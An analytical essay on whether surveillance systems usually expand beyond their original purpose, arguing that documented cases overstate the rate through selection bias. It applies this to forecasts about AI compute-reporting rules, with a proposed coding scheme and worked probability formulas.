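# Selection Bias in Judging How Often Surveillance Systems Expand Their Purpose

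## What is function creep, and what is the argument from its record?

Function creep is the growth of a data-collecting system beyond its original purpose. Eurodac, the European Union's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, is one example. It began operating in 2003 to help governments work out which member state had to examine an asylum application. Member states later opened it to the police to fight terrorism. *The rise of the Surveillance Databases*, an article by the London campaign group Privacy International, recounts how the EU's data protection supervisor objected that nobody had intended the fingerprints for that use.

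Writers also call this mission creep or surveillance creep, and they apply the idea well beyond government. In a workplace example from an essay by the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, an employer starts using the system that controls entry to the company grounds to track attendance or check that workers wear face masks. According to the essay, the term has no commonly agreed definition. The Dutch legal scholar Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found that hundreds of publications a year used the term to criticise some development, but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. Koops writes that authors typically feel no need to define or explain the concept because it is so familiar.

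When a government proposes a new system, people also use the history of function creep to predict what will happen to it. One new kind of system is compute reporting, a duty to tell a government about large AI training runs, the models they produce or the computing clusters that developers use. "Compute" is short for computing power. Developers measure the compute used to train a model in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and a rule can be limited to training runs above a very large number of them, such as 10²⁶. Under one proposed US rule, cloud companies would report the computing power that a foreign customer's training run would use, its expected start and end dates, some information about the model and the customer's cybersecurity practices, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law.

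Supporters of such rules worry about misuse too. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues argue that governments can monitor the training of advanced models because it takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which nobody can buy or run unnoticed. They also warn that control over compute can infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes, and suggest limits on what regulators may ask for, and from whom. The longer report they summarise, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), calls for researchers to analyse the trade-offs between security and privacy more carefully.

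### The argument in four steps

Written out, the argument from history has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many surveillance systems that began with a narrow purpose later expanded beyond it.
2. Those systems are typical of all surveillance systems that began with a narrow purpose.
3. Compute reporting is a surveillance system that begins with a narrow purpose.
4. So compute reporting will probably expand beyond its purpose.

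This argument reasons from a group of past cases to one new case. The group is the reference class, and the share of it that expanded within a stated time is the base rate. Suppose governments started 100 narrow databases in the same year, and 30 of them had gained a new purpose ten years later. The ten-year base rate is 30%, so someone who knew nothing else about the 101st database could reasonably put its chance of expanding within ten years at about 30%. The argument above uses the word "typical" in premise 2 where it should give a base rate.

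Premise 1 is hard to deny, but the number of cases it covers depends on what counts as an expansion of purpose. Giving police access to fingerprints collected from asylum seekers adds a new purpose. Collecting fingerprints from more people but using them as before is only coverage growth.

Premise 3 raises the question of which past systems resemble compute reporting. The databases that worry Privacy International hold the fingerprints and faces of millions of people, whereas a compute report describes a company and a training run. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a study of the US constitutional issues, distinguishes the reporting of objective figures, such as processing power and training time, from government access to the data that customers keep in the cloud. Most people would readily call such access surveillance, but it is more doubtful whether reporting figures counts. Lu also points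 out that the proposed US cloud rule required companies to flag training runs based partly on what the models might be capable of, without saying how to determine this. To judge capabilities, a company might need to examine the customer's own material as well as the usage figures, so the boundary between reporting figures and accessing customer data could be hard to maintain.

The conclusion uses the word "probably", so no one can check it without a numerical probability and a time limit. Which forecast is defensible depends on the reference class and on how strong premise 2 turns out to be.

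Premise 2 is open to selection bias, the error that arises when a case's outcome affects its chance of entering the record. In the example of the 100 imaginary databases, if journalists and scholars wrote about all 30 that expanded and none of the other 70, someone who read everything in print would see only expansion and might put the base rate near 100%. This can happen without anyone lying or exaggerating, because it is news when the police get access to asylum fingerprints, but not when some other register has a tenth uneventful year. The record may also understate creep, because agencies can keep new uses secret. Testing premise 2 therefore means asking how a list of documented cases can mislead about frequency, whether the record could understate creep, and what complete lists of systems show. Time and abolition also affect the count, since a young system has had little chance to expand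 and an abolished one can no longer do so.

### What the strongest claims rest on

Some authors state premise 2 as a rule without exceptions. Privacy International writes of government surveillance databases, "Invariably these databases expand in scope and aims." The group says this is no accident, because modular and interoperable designs encourage new uses.

The article supports the claim with cases, the clearest of which is Eurodac, whose purpose did change. The backers of goTravel, the United Nations' software for processing travellers' data, plan to integrate it with a border management system from the International Organization for Migration, but that plan may fail. Much of the remaining evidence concerns other harms. The British security service MI5 stored data that it had no legal right to hold, and an attacker put Argentine identity records up for sale. Both are serious, but neither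 gave a database a new official purpose.

Privacy International also says that it and its partners have long documented the expansion of such databases, and there is no reason to doubt it. But a record of expansions does not show how many databases have not expanded. The same article mentions that Interpol, the international police organisation, has 19 databases containing personal data. Somebody could check what each of the 19 was originally for and count how many have gained a purpose since, but the article does not do this. Its phrase "scope and aims" also combines two kinds of growth that may have very different frequencies, since a database can take in more people every year without gaining a new aim.

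*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system that links AI agents, programs that act on somebody's behalf, to a verified person or firm. A legal authority can learn the name behind an agent only by compelling two separate government agencies. The paper warns that officials who can trace serious criminals may over time use that power for administrative infractions, civil disputes or routine surveillance, and it calls this "the well-documented pattern of surveillance function creep".

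For that phrase He and colleagues cite four works: two by the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, one by Neil Richards, who works in the same field, and the article by Koops. They give no figure for how often creep occurs. Koops's article is odd support for "well-documented". Koops opens by calling function creep a well-known phenomenon, then writes: "Correction: it is a well-referenced phenomenon." The rest of the article provides an analysis of the concept, which the literature had lacked. Several of the people who wrote the 2026 paper belong to the organisations that built or run the Chinese system, so their warning goes against their own interest. That is a reason to think they are sincere about the risk, but it has no bearing on the base rate.

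Stanley and Steinhardt (2003) wrote in *Bigger Monster, Weaker Chains*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union, that surveillance systems "rarely remain confined to their original purpose". The preceding pages on video cameras describe better cameras and more of them, face recognition in several airports, talk of flying military drones at home, and a new centre in Washington from which officers could watch images from Metro stations and schools. The centre comes nearest to a change of purpose. The other examples are either predictions or increases in numbers or technical power.

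In *Function creep*, a Dutch article with many examples, Prins (2011) calls function creep "an inherent feature of innovation" but concludes that citizens can be a powerful check on it. Stanley and Steinhardt similarly call the expansion of centralised video surveillance "inevitable" once governments permit it, but say the wider trends can be stopped. Advocates write "invariably" and "inevitable" to get people to act, so it is perhaps unfair to read such sentences as statistics. Anyone who uses them to support premise 2, which is a statistical claim, is reading them that way.

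### Can, usually and always

Three claims tend to run together in this literature: that creep can happen, that it usually happens, and that it always happens.

Eurodac alone is enough to show that creep can happen. *Mission Creep in Newborn Screening and DNA Forensics*, published in *Texas Law Review*, makes a careful version of the claim about police use of blood samples that hospitals take from babies. It says that a project's original limits can expand "if guardrails are not in place", and it cites a survey which found that most US states had dealt insufficiently or not at all with police access. The survey counts states without adequate rules, but a state can lack a rule for years without its police ever asking for a sample.

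The claim that function creep can happen is weak, but it is enough to justify modest precautions. He and colleagues propose an independent oversight body with real power, periodic review with expiry dates for the tracing authority, and published statistics on its use. A legislator can support these measures without believing that creep is likely.

Proving that function creep always happens would require examples from every system, but a single counterexample would disprove it. A clean counterexample is hard to find because a believer can say that any system still running will creep eventually, so the best one is a system that kept to its purpose until it closed. Even that would not refute the claim that creep usually happens, and the argument about compute reporting needs only this weaker claim.

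It is easy to mistake what the history of the Danish police DNA database refutes. Bøge and Lauritsen tell that history in two stories in *Reassembling surveillance creep*. Denmark started the database in 2000 for a short list of serious crimes, including homicide, sexual assault and arson but not burglary. Police on the island of Bornholm noticed that burglars left cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles behind, and that a new laboratory technique could extract a DNA profile from the saliva on them. The law did not let them register known burglars, but it let them store unidentified traces from any crime scene, so they stored the traces and compared them with blood samples from people charged with burglary. Other districts copied the method, and in 2005 parliament changed the law to let the police register burglars too.

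The second story is about a plan to connect the police DNA databases of all EU countries. The network was due in August 2011. Some countries had no database, some governments could not get a majority for the necessary laws, and many of the software systems were incompatible. Five years after the deadline, the Danish database was still not fully connected.

Bøge and Lauritsen conclude that creep is not automatic and can be hard work. Their evidence counts against the view that surveillance spreads by its own force until it meets resistance, and it refutes the claim that every attempt at expansion goes smoothly. It does not refute the claim that every system expands, because the database they studied did expand, within months of its start. Two stories from one database also cannot show how often systems expand, and Bøge and Lauritsen note that few empirical studies of creep exist.

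The claim that creep usually happens requires the most evidence. It needs a defined group of systems, a stated period, and a count that includes the systems nobody found interesting. If "usually" means more than half, more than half of that group must have gained a new purpose in that period. Authors who make the claim often give a reason instead of a count. The American magazine Reason quotes one of them, the sociologist James Rule, on the National Security Agency's collection of telephone records. Rule argues that because the government has spent billions on its surveillance capabilities and faces an open-ended campaign against terrorism, officials are "far more likely" to find new uses for those capabilities than to let them wither.

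This argument about incentives is sensible and may well be right for the agency in question. But we can't infer from incentives how often pressure to expand a system's purpose succeeds. In the Danish case, that pressure was present in both stories, but incompatible software and a lack of majorities held it back in one of them.

Another slope argument, about AI, does not rely on history. *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms* (Togelius, 2023) argues that because the mathematical operations behind AI can run on any computer, developers will respond to a law restricting one method, or models above a certain size, by reaching the same capability another way. An effective law would therefore have to restrict those alternatives too, and eventually some authority would have to monitor what people compute on their own laptops and phones.

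The argument depends on what "effective" means. Governments often tolerate rules that some people evade, and such rules can stay narrow. Heim and colleagues would exclude small-scale computing from the start, because they think the most capable models are likely to come from a few developers with very large clusters. They concede that better algorithms and hardware keep lowering the compute needed for any given capability, which partly supports Togelius's argument. This dispute is about what enforcement technically requires, so a base rate drawn from fingerprint and DNA databases would not settle it. The growth Togelius fears would also mostly be in coverage, with far more computers monitored for the same declared purpose of keeping AI safe.

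## What counts as an expansion of purpose?

Estimating a base rate for function creep requires a rule that separates it from other changes to a system. The most careful attempt at such a rule is in Koops's article, which narrows the everyday meaning to an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity", a definition in which almost every word adds a condition.

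### Koops's definition, word by word

*Data-processing systems* include databases, camera networks, and offices that receive reports from companies, so compute reporting would qualify.

The system's *proper activity* is what it is supposed to do, which may differ from what people do with it. *Areas of Law*, an article in legal philosophy, similarly distinguishes between a function as any task people use a thing for and a function as a task the thing performs that helps explain why it exists or is maintained. Someone who lifts a table for exercise is using it as a weight, but the table's function is still to hold objects off the ground. Likewise, one police search of an asylum database would not change what the database is for. But if governments later kept paying for the database partly because the police relied on it, police work would become one of its functions.

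The *change* has to be one of kind. The first search of a fingerprint register for a terrorist suspect would qualify, even though it looks like any other search on the screen. Koops argues that the label "function creep" draws attention to such changes by marking an apparently linear change as non-linear.

A change can be public and still be *imperceptibly transformative*, as long as people fail to notice or admit how much it alters the system. Koops also uses this to separate function creep from innovation. In function creep, the change is "insufficiently acknowledged as transformative", so the discussion it calls for doesn't take place. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a paper on automated systems in American benefit offices, paraphrases Koops more strictly, as expansion "without an explicit decision". On that reading, hardly anything a parliament votes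 for could be function creep. The Danish police DNA database would have undergone function creep when officers began storing traces from burglaries, but not when a 2005 law let them register burglars. Koops's own wording could also cover a change that parliament votes for but ministers present as routine.

*Therewith contestable* means that the lack of acknowledgement itself makes the change open to objection. Nobody has openly justified the change, so people may fairly ask for a justification. The change is contestable even if nobody has asked for one.

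### How the definition selects cases

Koops wanted to structure debates about function creep, and the definition suits that aim, but it is much less suited to counting cases. Whether a change is open to objection is a matter of judgement, and outsiders often learn of a change only because somebody objected to it. Because the label is a criticism, a new use usually enters the literature as function creep when a writer objects to it.

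Suppose again that we have 100 imaginary databases, and that 40 of them each gained a new use within ten years. Of those 40 new uses, 25 were open to reasonable objection, and somebody objected to 10 of the 25 and called them function creep. The ten-year rate is 40% if we count all new uses, 25% if we count the contestable ones and 10% if we count only those that somebody called function creep. If campaigners then hired more staff and protested against another ten of the contestable uses, the 10% would become 20% without any change in the databases. Defining function creep by whether somebody objected therefore introduces selection bias before anyone has searched for a case. It also makes function creep look uniformly bad, because it excludes the new uses that nobody minded.

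People sometimes apply the label when the purpose has not changed. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes a US programme that checks regular extracts from health insurers' medical records for side effects. Investigators who saw a possible side effect wanted to break the data down by sex, ethnicity, age group or existing illness. The paper calls this "a form of 'mission creep'", although all these questions were about vaccine safety. The paper's main concern was that bigger extracts would take more of the insurers' time and money and make the routine monitoring a lower priority.

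Counting therefore requires a more neutral definition. A purpose expansion is any new use, user or aim added to a system after it starts, whether or not anybody objected or the people in charge admitted its importance. Only some of these expansions will be function creep in Koops's sense. Coders, the researchers who sort cases by written rules, can record objections separately.

### Depth, width and safeguards

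Systems can also become more intrusive without gaining a new purpose. The legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi sorts the changes along three axes in his Verfassungsblog essay *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022).

Depth is how much detail surveillance reveals about one person. In the 1960s, surveillance of telephone metadata in Sweden meant recording the numbers that somebody called from a landline. Today it can mean tracking a mobile phone's location from minute to minute. Naarttijärvi found that legislators had reused their analysis of the privacy risk almost word for word as the technology changed.

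Width is the range of people, groups or phenomena that surveillance can reach. Naarttijärvi places most discussion of function creep on this axis, along with the gradual spread of preventive surveillance in Sweden after a narrow terrorism law of the 1970s.

The third axis is safeguards against abuse. Naarttijärvi uses "safeguard rollback" for cases in which a surveillance power's purpose stays largely the same but the limits on it weaken. Usually legislators accepted the power because it came with strict limits, and later governments argued that those limits made it ineffective. The Swedish signals intelligence agency, for example, received permission in 2008 to collect communications from cables crossing the border. After a public outcry, the government promised to keep this work apart from law enforcement, so the police and the security service could receive relevant reports but could not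 direct the collection. In 2013 they gained the power to direct it, but in exchange they could no longer receive intelligence on matters under criminal investigation. In 2019 the government replaced that limit with a rule against using the information in such investigations.

Naarttijärvi presents the whole sequence as an example of rollback, but I would count the 2013 change as an expansion of purpose. It gave more bodies the power to direct collection, which added new users and arguably a new aim. I would count the 2019 change as a rollback because it weakened a limit on existing users. Rollbacks can still do harm even if they are left out of the count of purpose expansions, and somebody whose messages the agency intercepts may care more about the 2019 change than the 2013 one.

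The width axis should also be split, because it covers both coverage growth and new aims. Lowering the threshold for compute reporting would be coverage growth, while using the reports to check companies' tax returns would be a new aim.

Neither event would reveal a gradual shift between two purposes a system had from the start. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance* describes this possibility in welfare administration, where the same system both supports and controls claimants. The paper uses "drift" for a directional change "within an otherwise unchanged institutional purpose". If fraud control grew from a sideline into a benefit system's main work, a coder looking for new aims would find none. Recording how much of a system's use serves each aim might help, but few agencies are likely to publish that.

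### Is there a fixed purpose to start from?

All of this assumes that a system has an original purpose. Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, the AI Now essay with the workplace example, doubts that algorithmic systems have one in any useful sense. Developers build face recognition and similar systems for customers to repurpose, and this adaptability is a core feature. Kornweitz concludes that function creep is the normal way such systems operate, and that the word "creep" wrongly presents it as an exception. Whoever defines the purpose also decides what counts as a deviation, so in Kornweitz's view the baseline reflects the norms of the people in power.

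Kornweitz also describes a case in which the mere possibility of a new use of data put aid workers in danger. The UN's World Food Programme keeps biometric data on people who receive food aid. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data company with ties to the intelligence services, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would think they were supplying information to the United States. By the programme's account, Palantir had no access to the data on aid recipients.

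De Vries reaches a similar view from the study of public policy, arguing in *Hoe waarschijnlijk is function creep?* ("How likely is function creep?", 2011) that creep is a structural phenomenon inherent in policy development. Governments tend to apply their instruments to purposes that nobody intended when the instruments were new. But this claim assumes that we can find out what people did intend, which is all a baseline requires.

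A researcher can accept most of what Kornweitz claims about the technology and still have a baseline. A face recognition model may have no purpose of its own, but an airport that installs it has to give a reason. Under European data protection law, as *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) explains, whoever controls personal data must define the purpose at the outset and may not exceed it unless the new purpose is close enough to the old one or has a separate legal basis, such as consent or scientific research. A researcher can look up that declared purpose, or the one in a statute or a minister's speech, without determining what the software could do.

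Kornweitz anticipates part of this reply, noting that the law leaves unclear which purposes are compatible and that the broad mandates of police and intelligence agencies can override the restriction. Both points are right, but they show only that a legal baseline may be vague, not that there is none. It is harder to decide whose norms set the baseline. A coder who uses the statute adopts the lawmakers' view of what the system is for. That would be a poor way to judge whether the system is just, but it is a reasonable way to judge whether a government kept to its declared purpose, which is what the forecast about compute reporting concerns.

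The claim that functionality has no bounds also seems too strong as a description of practice. Aho (2025) argues in *Dataveillance, Design, and the Demise of Interpretive Flexibility* that designers who collect usage data remotely and adjust their products after release can discourage uses they did not prescribe. That only moves the freedom to repurpose a product from its users to its designers, who may want to repurpose it themselves. Still, if creep were the normal state of every algorithmic system, its rate would be 100% by definition, and nobody could use that figure to tell a risky reporting rule from a safe one.

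### A coding scheme

Coders first have to choose whether the unit is a law, a database or an agency's power. This choice can change the result, as it does for the EU's Visa Information System, a database of applications for short-stay visas. One regulation governs the database, and a separate act, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2008/633/JHA* (2008), lets police forces and the EU police agency Europol search it. If the unit is a law, police access expands neither law's purpose, because each law has had its own purpose from the start. If the unit is the database, police access may be an expansion. If the unit is Europol's power to consult databases, the visa system adds a database that Europol can search but doesn't change the purpose of that power.

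Larger units also have higher rates simply because they contain more databases. If each database has a 20% chance of gaining a new purpose within ten years, independently of the others, an agency that runs five has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, chance that at least one will. The database seems the best unit, because function creep is about what people do with data. For a reporting duty, the equivalent unit is the body of reports collected under it. If a new system takes over an old one's data, coders should treat the two as one system. Otherwise, a government could erase its history of expansions by renaming a register.

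Coders must next choose a baseline purpose, which they could take from the system's technical capacity, ministers' promises or the statute. Technical capacity is too broad, because a database that can be searched by name can already serve almost any agency, so almost no later use would exceed the baseline. Promises come closest to what the public heard, but ministers say different things to different audiences. The statute has a fixed text and a date, although its wording may be very broad. I would use the statute as the main baseline and record the official public justification next to it, so that readers can see where the two differ.

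Coders must also decide how precisely to describe the purpose. Adding burglars to the Danish police database only increased its coverage if its purpose was "to solve crimes", but expanded its purpose if that was to solve the serious crimes on its original list. The same choice would arise with the Chinese system for tracing AI agents if officials extended it from serious crimes to administrative infractions, as He and colleagues fear. The safest rule is to describe the purpose as precisely as the founding law does, since otherwise a coder can produce or remove an expansion by rewording the purpose.

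With the unit and the baseline fixed, coders can sort each change into one of five types. A single amendment may contain several.

| Type of event | Example | Purpose expansion? |
|---|---|---|
| New aim | Governments use asylum seekers' fingerprints to fight terrorism | Yes |
| New user | Swedish police gain the power to direct signals intelligence | Yes |
| New data | A register of names starts to hold photographs | Not by itself |
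| Coverage growth | A lower threshold makes more AI developers report | No |
| Safeguard rollback | Sweden lifts the limit on intelligence about matters under investigation | No |

Severity needs a separate grade, and the grade should depend on what changes for the people in the data. The amount of protest is a bad guide, because it would bring back the selection that the neutral definition removed. A simple scale could run from 0 to 3:

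- 0: the new use has no consequences for anyone in the data.
- 1: the same agency uses the data for a closely related task.
- 2: another agency gains access case by case, under conditions.
- 3: another agency gains routine access, or officials can penalise people for matters unrelated to the original collection.

Police access to the visa system would get a 2. An investigating unit has to send a reasoned request to a central access point. The access point checks that the search is necessary in a specific case of terrorism or other serious crime, and that there are reasonable grounds to expect the search to contribute substantially. In urgent cases, it checks afterwards. The Council wrote that it wanted in particular "to exclude routine access".

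If a government or court ends a new use, coders should keep the event and add an end date. They can then report both the share of systems that ever expanded and the share still serving the new purpose. Coders who read only the result of a court case might record a reversal that never happened. In April 2015, the European Parliament won a case in the EU's Court of Justice, which annulled the act that had fixed the starting date for police access to the visa system. But the Court kept the act's effects in place until a new one could replace it, and the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/1956* (2015) then fixed the same starting date again, so the legal basis for police access never lapsed.

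Finally, at least two people should code every system without seeing each other's answers. The percentage of systems on which they agree can mislead when expansions are rare. Suppose that each of two coders marks 5 of 100 databases as expanded, and that only one database is on both lists. They disagree about eight databases and agree about 92, which sounds excellent, although they hardly ever picked the same case. A standard correction is Cohen's kappa:

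κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Two coders who each marked 5% of the databases at random would agree on 90.5% of them (0.05² + 0.95²). Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With a kappa that low, the coders would need to rewrite the rules and start again.

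### Four hard cases

Almost any sensible rule would classify clear cases, such as police access to Eurodac, in the same way. Comparing a strict rule with a loose one shows how the choice of rule affects less clear cases. Under the strict rule, a system's purpose expands only if, after the system starts operating, someone with authority over it adds an aim or user that its founding law does not cover. Under the loose rule, the purpose expands as soon as anyone uses the system, or gains permission to use it, for something missing from the public justification given when the founding law passed.

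**A lawful use that nobody mentioned.** Suppose a law sets up a register of vehicle owners and allows searches for road tax "and other public purposes". Ministers talk only about road tax, but immigration officers search the register from its first week. The strict rule doesn't count this as an expansion, because the law always allowed the searches, but the loose rule does. Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act, which lets certain officials watch the public with cameras and other technology, is a partly similar real example. The University of Bristol's teaching page *Technology and “Mission Creep”* presents the Act as a law against serious crime and terrorism, then turns to a 2009 survey of local councils. If the Act's wording already allowed councils to watch people over smaller matters, councils that did so did not go beyond the law, but citizens who had heard only about terrorism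 could reasonably feel misled.

**Police access to the visa system.** The EU founded its visa system in June 2004 to exchange visa data between member states. In March 2005 the Council called for the authorities responsible for internal security to have access. It adopted the decision on police access in June 2008, 16 days before the date of the main regulation. The system began operating in consulates in North Africa on 11 October 2011, according to the European Commission (2012). By May 2013 it had processed about 2.9 million applications, according to Statewatch's *Law enforcement authorities to gain access to European visa database* (2013). Police access took effect on 1 September 2013.

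The strict rule gives "no" if coders use the date of the decision, since the system was not yet running in 2008, and "yes" if they use the date on which access began. I'll use the date of the decision. The loose rule gives "yes", because the police had become users of a system for exchanging visa data.

Defenders of the system could reply that security was among its aims from the beginning, but a coder should look for a document from 2004 before accepting this. The Council did write in the 2008 decision that the system should improve the common visa policy and "also contribute towards internal security", but the same decision let the police in, three years after the Council had asked for their access. *Eating the Cake Too* (2011), a note on a related court case, treats police access as a development of the rules of the Schengen area, whose members have abolished border checks between themselves,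 and not merely as police cooperation. This doesn't establish that police access was part of the database's original purpose, because the case was about whether Britain and Ireland could take part in adopting the decision.

A coder who accepts that police access was there from the start would still have to examine a clause in the regulation's current text, as reproduced by Eurlexa (2023). Under this clause, which is tied to a 2019 regulation on linking EU databases, the visa system also helps to correctly identify the people registered in it. Whether this is a new aim depends on how far the original list of purposes already covered identification.

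**A harmless new use.** States set up the sensor network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to detect nuclear explosions. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, they agreed to also pass some of its data to tsunami warning centres. This is a new aim with new users, so both rules count it, at severity 0. Koops's definition would probably exclude it, since the states agreed to the change openly and there is little to contest.

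**One-off abuse by an official.** Suppose a police officer uses a database to find a former partner's address. The strict rule excludes this because nobody with authority over the system approved it. The loose rule includes it. If 5,000 officials can search a database and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of abusing it in a given year, the chance of at least one abuse in ten years is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Under the loose rule, nearly every large database would therefore count as having expanded, and the results would mostly reflect how many people have access. Abuse belongs in a separate column, unless superiors learn of it and let it continue as a practice.

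| Case | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful use that nobody mentioned | No | Yes |
| Police access to the visa system | No | Yes |
| Tsunami warnings | Yes | Yes |
| One-off abuse | No | Yes |
| Share counted | 1 of 4 (25%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |

Only one case counts under the strict rule, and hardly anyone would worry about it. If we add Koops's condition of contestability, the share of cases that count under the strict rule falls to zero.

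Four cases chosen for their difficulty are no basis for estimating how often systems expand. In a realistic group, hard cases would be a minority, and the choice of rule would matter less. Suppose 20 of 100 databases clearly expanded, another 20 are hard cases, five of each kind, and the remaining 60 kept to their purpose. The strict rule gives 25% and the loose rule 40%. If half of the 60 took in more people, counting that growth in coverage as expansion would raise the loose figure to 70%.

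Neither rule quite suits a forecast, because someone who asks whether a proposed law will stay within its purpose wants to know about everything that happens after the law passes, including changes made before the system opens. Police access to the visa system should therefore count, dated to 2008. The tsunami warnings should count too, with their severity of 0 shown, while the lawful but unmentioned use and the one-off abuse should go into separate columns. Counting this way gives a rate of 30% for the 100 imaginary databases. Other rules are defensible, but coders should choose one before they look at the cases, because anyone who already knows the outcomes can pick the rule that gives the rate they expected.

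## How can a list of documented cases mislead about frequency?

Even a careful coding rule can give the wrong rate of expansion if coders apply it only to the documented record, meaning the systems that journalists, courts, campaigners and scholars have written about. The detection rate for an outcome is the chance that a system with that outcome enters the record. If systems that expand have a higher detection rate than systems that stay narrow, expansions will make up a larger share of the record than of all systems.

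### How systems enter the record

Journalists need an event to report, and an expansion usually provides one, with a dated decision, a minister who defends it and a critic who objects.

Courts are more selective still, because judges decide only the disputes that people bring to them. Someone whose fingerprints the police have searched may have grounds to sue, but a register used only for its original purpose gives rise to no such case. Lawyers also go on citing judgments for years, so one contested expansion can appear in many later articles.

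Campaign groups have few staff and good reason to assign them to cases where there is something to stop. Scholars then draw on the news reports, judgments and campaigners' files and select further, since a researcher who wants to understand function creep will naturally look for a system in which it happened.

Together these routes can make an expanding system much more likely to be documented than a narrow one. Suppose an expanding system has a 40% chance of getting into the news, a 30% chance of ending up in court and a 50% chance of attracting a campaigner or scholar, while the chances for a narrow system are 2%, 1% and 2%. If the routes are independent, the chance of being documented by at least one of them is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 79%, for the expanding system and about 5% for the narrow one. In reality the routes overlap, because a news report may prompt a lawsuit, so both totals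 would be somewhat lower.

The bias can arise even when nobody chooses cases badly. In *Determining What to Observe*, a chapter of their research design textbook, King, Keohane and Verba (1994) give an example from art history. Some cultures carved in stone, which survived, and others in wood, which decayed. This led some European scholars to underrate early African art. King, Keohane and Verba argue that anyone who works from historical evidence has to ask which kinds of events people were likely to record and which they were likely to ignore.

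Database size can distort the record even if writers pay no attention to outcomes. Suppose 60% of 200 large databases and 15% of 800 small ones expand their purpose, for a true overall rate of 24%. Writers cover half of the large databases and one in twenty of the small ones, because large databases affect more people. The record then contains 100 large databases, 60 of which expanded, and 40 small ones, 6 of which expanded. The recorded rate is 66 out of 140, or 47%, about twice the true rate. Long-lived systems could have a similar effect, since they have had more years to expand and to attract a writer.

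Readers remember some cases better than others. For a 1973 article on how people judge frequency, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman played people recorded lists naming 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 listeners who judged which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. Police searching refugees' fingerprints is easier to recall than a vehicle register that was never used for anything else.

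### From the recorded share to the true share

Let p be the share of systems that expand within a stated time, d₁ the detection rate for systems that expand, and d₀ the detection rate for systems that stay narrow. Out of N systems, Np expand, and Np·d₁ of those enter the record. The other N(1 − p) stay narrow, and N(1 − p)·d₀ of those enter it. Dividing the recorded expansions by all recorded systems cancels N:

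recorded share = p·d₁ / [p·d₁ + (1 − p)·d₀]

If p = 0.3, d₁ = 0.8 and d₀ = 0.05, then out of 1,000 databases, 300 expand and 240 of these enter the record, while 700 stay narrow and 35 of these enter it. Someone who read all 275 histories would find an expansion in 87% of them, nearly three times the true rate.

It is easier to work backwards with odds, meaning the number of systems that expanded divided by the number that did not. The recorded odds are the true odds multiplied by d₁/d₀, so:

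true odds = recorded odds × d₀/d₁

In the example, the recorded odds are 240/35, or about 6.9. Multiplying by 0.05/0.8 (one sixteenth) gives true odds of about 0.43, or 3 to 7, which is a share of 30%.

The bias depends only on the ratio of the detection rates, so a record with 8% of the expansions and 0.5% of the narrow systems would also consist of 87% expansions. A literature can therefore grow tenfold without becoming less biased. The reader's memory acts as a second pair of detection rates. If someone remembers half of the recorded expansions but only a fifth of the recorded narrow systems, the ratio rises from 16 to 40, and about 94% of the cases they recall will be expansions.

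Now suppose that 90% of the systems in some record expanded. The true share depends on how much more likely expanding systems were to enter the record:

| d₁/d₀ | True share that expanded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 16 | 36% |
| 50 | 15% |
| 100 | 8% |

When the recorded share is already high, it also changes little as the true share rises. With a ratio of 16, doubling the true share from 30% to 60% would raise the recorded share only from 87% to 96%. If narrow systems never enter the record, d₀ is zero and the recorded share is 100% for any p above zero. A list made up entirely of expansions therefore can't be used to estimate the base rate, however long it is.

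A list of documented cases does set a minimum for the share of systems that expanded, if we know how many systems there are. If 240 of 1,000 databases have documented expansions, at least 24% have expanded. Knowing the total number of systems is therefore more useful than another hundred case histories.

King, Keohane and Verba advise researchers who cannot avoid selection bias to work out its direction and, if possible, its size, and then to adjust their estimates. For function creep, that means estimating d₀/d₁. A researcher could draw systems at random from an official list, find out which ones expanded their purpose, and check how many in each group the literature mentions. Secret expansions would complicate this, because they lower d₁ and are hard to find by any method.

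### What can cases chosen by their outcome show?

Political scientists have argued for decades about a related practice they call selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases because they share the outcome the researcher wants to explain.

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, tested how choosing cases by their outcome had affected a popular explanation of economic growth. Scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico because their economies grew so fast. All five governments had tightly controlled workers, and many of the scholars concluded that this contributed to growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 for labour repression and compared the scores with their growth per head from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries, differences in repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In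 a larger sample that included slow-growing countries from other regions, the figure was 7%, and the relationship was slightly negative. In the published version of the article, Geddes retested three well-known studies on cases chosen without regard to outcome and reached different conclusions each time.

Specialists chose the East Asian sample for its region, but average growth there was 5.2% a year, against 1.0% in Africa, so choosing by region amounted to choosing by growth. A scholar who generalises from police databases alone to all surveillance systems makes the same mistake if police databases expand more often than other kinds.

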